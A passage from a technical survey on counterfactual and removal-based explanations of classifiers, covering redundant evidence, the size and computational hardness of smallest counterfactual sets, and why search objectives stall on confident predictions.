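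Single removals can still matter when the probability is high. One e-SNLI classifier gave a 99% probability that "Two women are at a bar" follows from "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar." Of 18 single deletions, 17 left the answer unchanged. Deleting "women" from the longer sentence changed it to "neutral", with a probability of 93%. No other word in that sentence indicates that the people are women, so the deletion removed the only evidence of it.

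Pham and colleagues also found scores near zero that were caused by how the word was removed. Input marginalization replaces a word with BERT's guesses and averages the classifier's outputs. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT guesses "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the method nearly always puts back the word it was meant to remove. Although the method uses log-odds, the scores for such words stayed near zero, even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer.

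### Facts that a document repeats

Showing that evidence is redundant requires comparing the effect of removing one copy with the effect of removing all of them. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for questions about long documents. In one report, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark lists only the first chart as the source of the answer.

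Yuan and colleagues found such a copy outside the listed location for 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark and 28.1% in another. A language model did the annotation, and two people checked a sample of 60 questions. Their corrections suggest that the true figure is closer to a third in both benchmarks. In one of the benchmarks, 54% of the questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% for tutorial slides.

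In the masking test, four models received six pages at a time, always including a copy of the required fact. For the questions that a model answered correctly, the test then covered either the listed location or every known location of the fact.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, listed location covered | Still correct, all locations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
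| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct under the first mask but became wrong under the second. Removing one location would wrongly suggest that these answers did not depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only about 4% to 10% of answers. Where the pages stated a fact only once, covering it left 11% to 33% of the answers correct.

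This is stronger evidence of redundancy than the zebra photograph. The outcome is a right or wrong answer, so a compressed probability cannot explain the result, and the test also masks both copies together. However, the samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that always contained a copy. The two highest results for answers that survived both masks are also hard to interpret, because some values remained visible in a figure or a logo. Both models failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, InternVL3 narrowly and GPT-6.1 clearly, mostly because supposedly unique facts were still somewhere in the input.

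Covering every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. The model may have combined the copies (overdetermination), or used one with the other as a backup (preemption). *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a similar case, in which one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the expected responsibility given what people know. When two copies have the same effect, an explainer with access only to inputs and outputs can do no better than such an average.

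### Should a copy count for nothing?

Not everyone regards a zero score for redundant evidence as a mistake. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating an instruction should not make it look more important. Their method, RISE, scores each part $C_i$ of a prompt by the information it provides about the output $T$ beyond what the rest of the prompt provides:

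$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

The method then divides each score by the total. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with a traveller who asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, person B repeats this, and the traveller turns left. They want A to get the credit and B almost none.

The formula does not achieve this. It treats A and B interchangeably, so if their advice is identical, neither adds anything to the other and both score zero, as Sengupta and colleagues themselves prove. They also state that adding a redundant part leaves the original parts' scores unchanged, but adding an exact copy of a part reduces that part's score to zero.

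In a test on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, using the small language model GPT-2, RISE and removing one part at a time gave identical results. Both averaged 0.0139 on a measure of how far credit was split between overlapping passages, compared with 0.84 for scores based on the model's attention weights. The agreement is plausible, because both methods measure what a part adds when everything else is present. This is useful for shortening a prompt, but if every copy of a passage scores zero, the scores leave out evidence that supports the decision.

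### When the evidence is not in the input

A language model may give the same output without a passage because it learned the same fact in training. The learned fact works like another copy of the evidence that an explainer cannot delete. If what the model learned is enough for the decision, removing every passage barely changes the output, and the decision appears to depend very little on the input.

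Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by comparing four attribution methods before and after training models on some of the material that they later supplied as passages. The three methods that use the log-probability of the response gave lower scores after training, although the passages were the same. The rankings also changed, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the same order. For all four methods, using the scores to judge whether the model had already learned a passage gave the right answer about half the time, as guessing would. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

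In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one throughout the passages instead of removing it, then asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the original value for 220 claims without any passages. In 191 of these cases, it followed the altered passage when given one. Deleting all the passages in those 191 cases would have left the original answer unchanged and suggested that they played no part, even though altering a passage changed the answer.

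## How many elements must be removed to change a confident decision?

Deleting one element does not change the decision in Example R or Example A. The number of elements an explainer must delete depends on how far each deletion lowers the log-odds, and the probability of the full input gives no information about that.

### When contributions add up

Suppose the log-odds of a two-class decision are a starting value $b$ plus a fixed contribution $w_i$ from each element that is present:

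$$\ell = b + \sum_i w_i$$

Removing a set $E$ leaves log-odds of $\ell - \sum_{i \in E} w_i$, so the decision changes when the removed contributions add up to more than $\ell$. Removing $k$ elements can lower the log-odds by at most the sum of the $k$ largest contributions. Removing elements in descending order of contribution until their total exceeds $\ell$ therefore gives a smallest counterfactual set. Elements with negative contributions stay, because removing them would raise the log-odds.

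In Example A, the review's log-odds are 9. Removing "superb" lowers them by 4, also removing "moving" brings the total reduction to 7, and also removing "funny" brings it to 9.5. The smallest set that changes the decision therefore contains three of the four words and leaves log-odds of −0.5. It is also the only counterfactual set in the example. Deleting "long" as well brings the log-odds to exactly zero, which is a tie, so removing more elements can undo a change of decision.

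*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that this procedure is optimal for a perceptron, a linear classifier with yes-or-no inputs. Its version of the problem also allows absent features to be switched on, but the argument is the same. It leaves out the probability curve because a trained network's decisions depend on the logits.

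With more than two classes, the predicted class $c$ has a separate lead $m_j = z_c - z_j$ over each rival $j$. Let $w_{ij}$ be the part of that lead that element $i$ contributes, and let $k_j$ be the number of elements, taken from the largest $w_{ij}$ down, whose sum first exceeds $m_j$. The smallest counterfactual set then has

$$k = \min_{j \neq c} k_j$$

elements. The rival that overtakes the predicted class is not always the runner-up. Suppose a classifier sends a customer's message to "billing", with these leads:

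| | Lead over "technical" | Lead over "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 3 | 5 |
| Contributed by "invoice" | 1.5 | 6 |
| Contributed by "charged" | 1 | 1 |
| Contributed by "twice" | 1 | 1 |

"Technical" is the runner-up, but it wins only if all three words are deleted. "Refund" wins if "invoice" alone is deleted, because that word was strong evidence against a refund. An explainer that tested only the runner-up would report that three words must be deleted when one is enough. The calculation has to use the predicted class's lead over each rival separately, because the log-odds of the predicted class combine all rivals inside a logarithm and so are not a sum of contributions, even when every logit is.

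### Temperature changes the probability but not the set

Dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$ divides both the log-odds and the contributions by $T$, so the condition $\sum_{i \in E} w_i / T > \ell / T$ holds for the same sets as before. The counterfactual sets also stay the same when elements interact, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest and every altered input therefore keeps its class. However, changing $T$ can give the predicted class any probability between $1/K$ and 1.

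The size of the smallest set depends on how large the log-odds $\ell$ are relative to the contributions of single elements. If no element contributes more than $w_{\max}$, the set must have more than $\ell / w_{\max}$ elements. For Example A that is $9/4 = 2.25$, so at least three. Two other classifiers could have the same log-odds of 9, and so the same probability of 0.99988, but require very different numbers of deletions. In one, a single word might contribute 10 units, so deleting it would change the decision. In the other, the log-odds might start at −1 and increase by 0.1 for each of 100 words, so an explainer would have to delete 91 of them.

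*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related limit for any classifier. An alteration can change the predicted class only if the shift in that class's logit plus the largest shift in any rival's logit is at least as large as the original margin. Small logit shifts therefore cannot change a decision with a wide margin, but the limit does not determine how many elements must be removed to produce larger shifts.

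Compressing a model can have an effect similar to changing the temperature. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a typed decision model in several ways and divided the share of changed decisions by the average total-variation distance between the old and new probabilities. The median ratio was 0.92 when the weights were rounded and 0.07 when whole layers were deleted. Deleting layers changed the probabilities a lot but left most decisions the same. The paper describes this as a shift of scale.

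Some explainers stop at a chosen probability instead of a change of class, and their results do depend on temperature. In Example A, the differences are large:

| Temperature | Probability of the full review | Fewest words deleted to change the decision | Fewest words deleted to reach 0.90 or less | Fewest words kept to reach 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99999998 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99988 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
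| 2 | 0.989 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 3 | 1 | impossible |

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses a rule like the one in the last column, searching for small sets of pixels that still give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.99. Depending on the network, between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 complete test images reached that threshold. Recalibrating a network with a different temperature would change both that count and the sizes of the sets without changing the network's predicted classes.

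*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) requires an explanation to keep a set share of the original confidence, which has the same drawback. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) looks for changes that lower the confidence to a level such as 40%. This suits someone who wants to know why the confidence is so high, but it doesn't explain the decision.

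Setting a threshold as a fraction of the log-odds can make it independent of temperature. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) requires sufficient sets to guarantee 25%, 50% or 75% of the original prediction score as well as the class. These sets were often only modestly larger than ordinary sufficient sets, and in a substantial number of cases they were no larger.

### Every counterfactual set must hit every sufficient set

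A sufficient set keeps the decision the same no matter which other elements are removed. If a set $E$ shares no element with some sufficient set $S$, removing $E$ leaves $S$ intact, so the decision doesn't change. A counterfactual set must therefore contain at least one element of every sufficient set. If a text contains $k$ sufficient sets, no two of which share an element, at least $k$ elements must be removed to change the decision.

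Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger, two-way relationship in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. The minimal counterfactual sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. Their proof covers changes of value, and it also applies to deletion if an element can only change to "absent".

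Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. The tree predicts "reads" if the post is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short post by a known author in a new thread, making the post long reverses the prediction, and so does changing both the thread and the author. The minimal counterfactual sets are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. The minimal sets that share a feature with each of these are {length, thread} and {length, author}, and fixing the features in either one guarantees the prediction. They list only {length, thread} and call it the only sufficient set, but {length, author} is also sufficient, because the tree always predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author.

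In Example R, each of the two phrases is a sufficient set on its own. They share no elements, so an explainer must delete both to change the decision, and deleting both is enough. With ten interchangeable phrases, it would have to delete all ten, even if the probability were only 0.62.

The evidence for the decision is also redundant in Example A, although deleting any positive word lowers the log-odds. "Funny" is sufficient for the decision, because the log-odds are still 2 when only "funny" and "long" remain. "Superb" and "moving" are each sufficient too, so all three words must be deleted to change the decision.

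Changing a decision takes at least as many deletions as there are non-overlapping sufficient sets, but it can take more. Suppose three words each add 2 to a starting log-odds of −3. The log-odds are 3 with all three words, 1 with two and −1 with one, so changing the decision takes two deletions. Any two words form a minimal sufficient set, but any two such pairs overlap, so counting non-overlapping sets gives a minimum of only one.

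The duality also applies to elements with a leave-one-out score of zero, such as the two phrases in Example R. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that an element belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal counterfactual set.

### Finding a smallest set is hard in general

Sorting the contributions works only when they are additive. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, deciding whether at most $k$ changes can alter the class is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

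The proof uses the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. This is easy to adapt to deletion. Suppose each point is a word, and a classifier predicts "positive" as long as both words at the ends of some line are present. Each line is then a sufficient pair, and changing the decision means deleting at least one word from every pair. Finding the fewest words to delete is the original problem, so a method that did this efficiently for all neural networks would solve it efficiently too.

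The difficulty depends on the type of classifier and on the type of explanation:

| Classifier | Smallest change that alters the class | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |

For neural networks, it is hard even to check that a given set of inputs is sufficient to guarantee the decision, because the check has to cover every combination of values the other inputs can take.

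Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) surveyed results of this kind in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and found that the problem is also hard for most ensembles, which combine several models. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximate answer within even an exponential factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with yes-or-no inputs.

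That theorem is less damaging to removal-based explanations than it sounds. It concerns minimising a quantity that combines the size of the change with the squared distance between the model's output and the requested output. A counterfactual set can't have more elements than the text, so any set that changes the decision on a 100-word review is at most 100 times as large as the smallest one. The exponential factor must therefore come from failing to reach the requested output rather than from finding sets that are too large.

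These results all describe the worst case. Artelt and colleagues recommend studying average cases and accepting a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often compute smallest hitting sets in practice, although that problem is also NP-hard. The hardness does not depend on the probability being near one, because rescaling the logits turns a hard case at 0.9999 into an equally hard one at 0.6.

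### Decisions that no removal changes

Sometimes no counterfactual set exists. If the review in Example A did not contain "long", deleting all its words would bring the log-odds to zero but not below. A classifier with a strong bias towards one class can also keep its decision after every word is deleted.

Brom and Weigang tested how often typed decision models make the same decision when the whole text is deleted, by giving them an empty text with the same five options. The decision matched the one for the full text in 21% to 23% of cases for a multilingual version of Laya and 27% to 29% for Jev, compared with 20% expected by chance. After the same version of Laya was fine-tuned on Portuguese requests, its decisions matched in 41.9% of cases. Given an empty text, the fine-tuned version chose whichever of the five options was most frequent in its training data 65.7% of the time. Even where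 the decisions matched, deleting only part of the text might still change the decision.

The problem is worse for explanations that must hold for every possible replacement. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a classifier that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. For a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. It makes the same suggestion if the day is mild, if the friend prefers climbing, or if the day is mild and the friend prefers skiing. So whichever part of the input is changed, some replacement leaves the suggestion the same. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no explainer can always return a part of the input for which every replacement changes the decision. Explanations based on deletion have a weaker requirement, because each element has only one replacement.

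### Does a probability near one mean a large set?

Contributions vary widely in size, so higher log-odds do not necessarily mean larger counterfactual sets. In one example from Brom and Weigang, the fine-tuned version of Laya classified a Portuguese request for the time difference between California and New York as a time conversion, with a probability of 0.997. Deleting the word "horária", which marks the difference as one of time, lowers the probability by 0.995 and the log-odds by roughly 12 units, from 5.8 to about −6.

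The second example is a request for notifications about calendar events. The model chose "calendar_set" with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. Brom and Weigang attribute this to redundant evidence. The decision may also depend little on the input, since this is the version of Laya that often makes the same decision without any text.

These examples show that a decision at 0.997 can depend on one word. They don't rule out that more confident decisions generally take more deletions to change, because the more confident decision was also the one that survived. Brom and Weigang provide broader evidence from an experiment on 200 Portuguese requests, in which they repeatedly added whichever typo most lowered the probability of the original decision.

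| Typos allowed | Decisions changed, Laya as released | Decisions changed, Laya fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 59% |
| 3 | 96% | 77.5% |

The decisions that changed in the fine-tuned model had a median probability of 0.9999 before the attack, and 88% of the Portuguese ones had a probability of at least 0.99. The model may be that confident about most requests, so comparing the decisions' original log-odds is more informative. The log-odds of decisions that needed one, two or more typos to change overlapped across the whole range, so they could not be used to predict which decisions would survive the attack.

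In one English example, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather query, with a predicted probability of 0.9993, to playing music, with 0.33. The typo removed the only informative word, as a deletion would have, but it also added an unfamiliar string that may have affected the answer. The number of typos needed to change a decision is therefore only a rough guide to the number of deletions needed.

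### Distance to the boundary and nearby data

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied what makes a decision easy to change, using the numerical representations that pretrained networks compute from images and texts. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representations. They then moved each representation in small steps towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius, and recorded how often the class changed. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary as

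$$d \approx \frac{z_c - z_r}{\lVert \nabla (z_c - z_r) \rVert}$$

where $z_c - z_r$ is the margin and the denominator measures how fast the margin can change. A temperature divides both by the same number and cancels out, so this distance, like the size of the smallest counterfactual set, does not depend on how confident the classifier looks. The second quantity they measured was local data support, the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the runner-up class.

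Classifiers with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in the share of their decisions that the search changed. For two networks classifying images of handwritten digits, accuracy differed by about one percentage point or less, but the share of changed decisions differed by 65 points. For two language models classifying film reviews, accuracy was practically equal and the share differed by 19 points. Some of this may reflect the fixed search radius, which can be large for one network's representations and small for another's.

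That objection does not apply to their next experiment, which kept the representations fixed and retrained only the linear classifier from different starting values. The share of changed decisions still varied considerably, while accuracy hardly changed. Across the datasets, distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy or training loss, and adding local data support improved the prediction further. However, the experiments moved points in a continuous space, whereas deleting elements can move an input to only a limited number of points, so a boundary may be close even when no deletion leads towards it.

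### The missing measurement

No published study appears to compare the probability of a decision with the smallest number of input elements whose removal changes it. In the closest work, *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a linear text classifier's decision. The number of examples rose as the probability moved away from 0.5, but removing a small set was enough to reverse many confident predictions. In one case, the classifier wrongly judged a favourable film review to be negative, and removing one superficially similar review from the training data would have corrected it.

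The comparison covers only predictions for which the search found a set. It found one for about 80% of film reviews but only about 10% of student essays, so the most stable predictions may be missing. The sets it found may also not be the smallest possible. For film reviews represented by word counts, a simple search returned sets averaging 247 examples, while an improved search returned sets averaging 151.

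Removing words in order of estimated importance until the decision changes gives only an upper limit on the smallest number that must be removed, so a poor ranking can make a fragile decision look robust. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), this method removed an average of 77% of the words on one dataset with a standard attention-based ranking and 34% with a modified form of attention.

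For short texts, the smallest counterfactual set for each request can already be found exactly and compared with the log-odds of the full text, because Brom and Weigang queried every subset of each request's units. Jev's rounding would have little effect on the set sizes, since they depend only on which option wins.

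## Why do searches for a counterfactual stall on a confident prediction?

An explainer can query all 256 subsets of a text with eight units, but for a text of 100 words, testing only the sets of up to three words takes 166,750 queries. Explainers therefore build a counterfactual set step by step and use the change in the classifier's output to choose each step. If the output doesn't change, they have no basis for choosing the next step.

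### Best-first removal

Martens and Provost designed a search of this kind for documents, known as SEDC. It works as follows:

1. Remove each element on its own and query the classifier.
2. If any removal changes the class, return the removed set.
3. Otherwise, take the set whose removal lowered the score of the predicted class most, and add each remaining element to it in turn.
4. Query the classifier on these larger sets and go back to step 2.

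In Example A, SEDC removes "superb", "moving" and "funny" in that order, because each removal lowers the log-odds the most at its step. The search takes at most nine queries on altered reviews. For a 100-word text with a three-word counterfactual set, it would take at most 297 queries. Martens and Provost proved that SEDC always finds a smallest set if the classifier is linear.

A probability near one does not disturb this search as long as the explainer receives enough digits, because the probability and the log-odds rank the removals identically. But rounding can hide the differences between removals. At a temperature of 0.5, all the log-odds in Example A double, and removing any single word gives a probability of 1.00 to two decimals, so SEDC has to choose at random. If it removes "superb", the next removals give 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, and it can rank them again. If it removes "long", the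 next three removals all give 1.00, and it has to choose at random again.

### Searching among irrelevant words

More digits do not help when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the message in Example R contains the two refund phrases and 18 other words that the classifier ignores. Removing any one of these 20 elements leaves the log-odds at exactly 5, so SEDC picks one at random, and nine times out of ten it picks an irrelevant word. After it removes an irrelevant word, removing any second element also leaves the log-odds at 5. The log-odds change only when the search has already removed one refund phrase and tries removing the other.

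If the search keeps extending the set it picked, it removes seven elements on average, up to and including the first of the two phrases. The next step finds the other phrase. The returned set then has eight elements on average, six of them irrelevant, although the smallest set has two. With ten interchangeable phrases among the 20 elements, the returned set would have about 18 elements on average, although the smallest has ten. Removing either returned set changes the decision, but both are far from minimal, and a reader would think that the irrelevant words mattered.

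Removing several elements at once can reveal effects that single removals miss. LIME, a widely used attribution method, removes random groups of elements and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Suppose each element is missing from half of the altered messages, independently of the others. The log-odds then average 5 when the first phrase is present and 1 when it is absent, because the second phrase is also missing half the time. The linear model gives each phrase a weight of 4 and each irrelevant word about zero, so a search that removes elements in order of weight removes the two phrases first.

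Estimating weights from a sample of altered messages works less well when the original has more interchangeable phrases. With ten such phrases, only one altered message in 1,024 would be missing all of them. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five such messages, too few to estimate the weights reliably.

### SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C on 13 datasets

Ramon and colleagues turned this idea into two search methods. LIME-C ranks the elements with LIME and removes them in order from the top until the class changes. SHAP-C does the same with approximate Shapley values. They compared both with SEDC on ten datasets of human behaviour, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked, and three text datasets. For each dataset they trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier and explained up to 300 positive predictions. A method succeeded if it found a set of at most 30 elements within five minutes, and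 SEDC also had to finish within 50 iterations.

| Classifier and data | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of 13 datasets | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear, average of 13 datasets | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Nonlinear, Facebook likes | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Nonlinear, dating-site ratings | 77.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Nonlinear, fraud | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, Flickr | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

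SEDC did well on linear classifiers but fell behind on several nonlinear ones. Ramon and colleagues explain that, as in Example R, no single removal changed the score for some nonlinear models, so SEDC continued with a random element and ran out of iterations. They don't distinguish redundant evidence from output saturation, either of which could keep the score from changing, and they don't relate the failures to the predicted probability.

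The other failures in the table have different causes. The Flickr users had only about three elements each, few enough for SEDC to test every combination, so most of those decisions probably had no counterfactual set. In the fraud data, SHAP-C's linear model gave every element a weight of zero for the unexplained cases. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 7,000 altered inputs raised SHAP-C's success rate to as much as 100%.

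Where all three methods succeeded, they usually found small sets of similar size, with medians between one and 4.5 elements. The averages for the nonlinear Facebook classifier differed more, at 8.3 elements for SEDC, 3.6 for LIME-C and 4.1 for SHAP-C. These figures exclude every decision on which at least one method failed, so they probably understate how large the sets become when a search is poorly guided. A random search, which gives some idea of that size, needed a median of 22 removals on the dating-site data, compared with 2.5 for SEDC.

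SEDC was usually the fastest method, with a median time below one second on every dataset, but its times varied widely. On the nonlinear Facebook classifier, the middle half of its searches took between 0.02 and 2.03 seconds, compared with 0.32 to 0.55 for LIME-C, which queries the same number of altered inputs whether a decision is easy or hard to change. Ramon and colleagues suggest combining the two by using LIME to set the order in which SEDC tries the elements.

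### Changing the decision first and shrinking the set later

An explainer can also avoid the ties by ignoring the scores and using only the predicted class. It can delete the whole text and then put the elements back one at a time, leaving out only those whose return would restore the original decision. In Example R with 18 irrelevant words, this takes 21 queries and returns exactly the two phrases. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a method with a similar structure for tables, images and text, which first looks for any change that alters the class, however large, and then refines it.

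The refined set can depend on the order in which the method puts words back. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 1.5 and 1.5, putting the strongest word back first leaves the two weaker words as the counterfactual set, although removing the strongest word alone would have changed the decision. The method also has no starting point if removing the whole text doesn't change the decision.

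### Four objectives for gradient descent

When the input features are continuous, such as pixel values or income, an explainer with access to the model's gradients can adjust all of them at once. It defines an objective that falls as the input approaches the other class, then minimizes it by gradient descent. The slope at the start depends on the objective.

For a two-class decision with log-odds $\ell$ and probability $p$ for the original class, these are four common choices and their slopes with respect to $\ell$:

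| Objective to minimise | Slope | At $\ell = 9$ | At $\ell = 2$ | Just before the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance of the target's probability from one, $p^2$ | $2p^2(1-p)$ | 0.00025 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability of the original class, $\ln p$ | $1-p$ | 0.00012 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy towards the target, $-\ln(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Hinge loss on the margin, $\max(0, \ell)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

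The first slope contains the factor $p(1-p)$ from the softmax and is about 1,000 times as steep at the boundary as at the start of Example A. The second slope is also close to zero there. Cross-entropy towards a named target class has almost its full slope when the classifier is most confident in the original class, and the hinge loss has a constant slope up to the boundary.

With more than two classes, the same contrast appears in the gradient with respect to the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy for a class $y$ as

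$$(p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$$

If $y$ is the predicted class and $p_y$ is near one, every term is close to zero, so a search that tries to increase this cross-entropy has almost no gradient to follow. If $y$ is instead a target class with a probability near zero, the expression is close to $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_y$, the gradient of the difference between the logits of the predicted class $c$ and the target.

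A small slope is more likely to stall a search when the objective also penalises distance from the original input, as objectives for counterfactuals usually do. Without that penalty, many optimisers can compensate by enlarging small steps. Suppose the log-odds for the original class are $9 - x$, where $x$ is a feature that starts at zero, and the penalty is $0.005x^2$. A search that directly maximises the target class's probability, minus the penalty, gets stuck at about $x = 0.012$, where the penalty starts to rise faster than the probability. If the search instead minimises cross-entropy towards the target class, plus the same penalty, the only minimum is at about $x = 11.1$, where the target class has a probability of 0.89.

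### Evidence from adversarial attacks

Researchers first compared these objectives in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested seven objectives on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The objectives based on cross-entropy or logits always found an altered image that the classifier assigned to the requested class. Three based on differences or thresholds in probability succeeded in 44% to 74% of average cases and 17% to 59% of the worst cases, depending on how the search kept pixels within their valid range.

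Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to an imbalance between the objective and the distance penalty. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The objective therefore needs an enormous weight for the search to start moving, and that weight later leaves the distance penalty with almost no effect. They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, which changed the images by about a quarter more than the hinge loss on the logits, but the table above shows that cross-entropy towards a target starts steep. A likelier reason for the larger changes is that cross-entropy still has a gradient after the class has changed, while the gradient of the hinge loss drops to zero at the boundary.

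Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits alone can greatly affect an attack's success. They attacked an image classifier through the log-probability of the correct class and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, made the same attack much more effective. They also proposed a new objective that divides the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so that any such constant cancels out. This objective needs at least three classes. On classifiers trained to resist small changes, their improved attack left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the new objective. The logit-based searches thus changed decisions that had wrongly appeared stable under the cross-entropy search. All these attacks were limited to small changes in the pixels,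 so the figures do not measure how often a search for an explanation would fail.

### What counterfactual explainers minimise

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, trace the usual objective for counterfactual explanations to Wachter and colleagues. It adds a penalty for distance to a loss that measures how far the output is from the requested value. The loss that Wachter and colleagues use is the squared error:

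$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The search can stall when $f$ returns a probability, because the slope of the loss then contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is nearly zero for a confident prediction. When $f$ returns an unbounded score, such as a predicted grade, the loss is instead steepest far from the requested value. Wachter and colleagues raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the requested value and start from several random points, which can free a stuck search but takes longer.

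DiCE, introduced by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, looks for several different counterfactuals at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives DiCE's objective as the average loss plus the average distance, minus a reward for diversity. Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss on the log-odds, so the gradient of the loss doesn't vanish when the original prediction is confident.

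### Exact solutions for linear classifiers

For some classifiers, an explainer can avoid these difficulties altogether. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2 - \ln p_k(x)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the original input, $k$ the target class and $\lambda$ the weight on distance. If the logits are linear in the input, this function has exactly one minimum, and a descent method cannot get stuck elsewhere. They warn that replacing $-\ln p_k$ with $-p_k$ destroys this property and seems to create a useless minimum very near the original input, as in the example with the penalty $0.005x^2$.

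With two classes, the best counterfactual always lies on a straight line from the original input, in the direction that changes the log-odds fastest, so finding it means solving one equation with one unknown. With more classes, the search uses Newton's method, which takes into account the function's curvature as well as its slope. It needed around ten iterations and between 1 and 100 milliseconds, even with 131,072 features. In four fifths of the test problems, the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability, so a near-zero starting probability did not stall the search.

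These solvers do not replace a search over deletions, because they use Euclidean distance, which favours small changes to many features. For a document represented by weighted word counts, the solution adjusts the value of every word that distinguishes the two classes and may not correspond to any real text. The solvers also require a linear classifier, for which SEDC already finds a smallest set of words. They are useful here mainly as evidence that confidence alone need not make a counterfactual hard to compute.

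### Plateaus in image classifiers

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactual searches on deep image classifiers can get stuck on plateaus, where the classifier's output hardly changes, or in local minima. They train a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients. They search with those gradients but stop only when the original classifier changes its decision.

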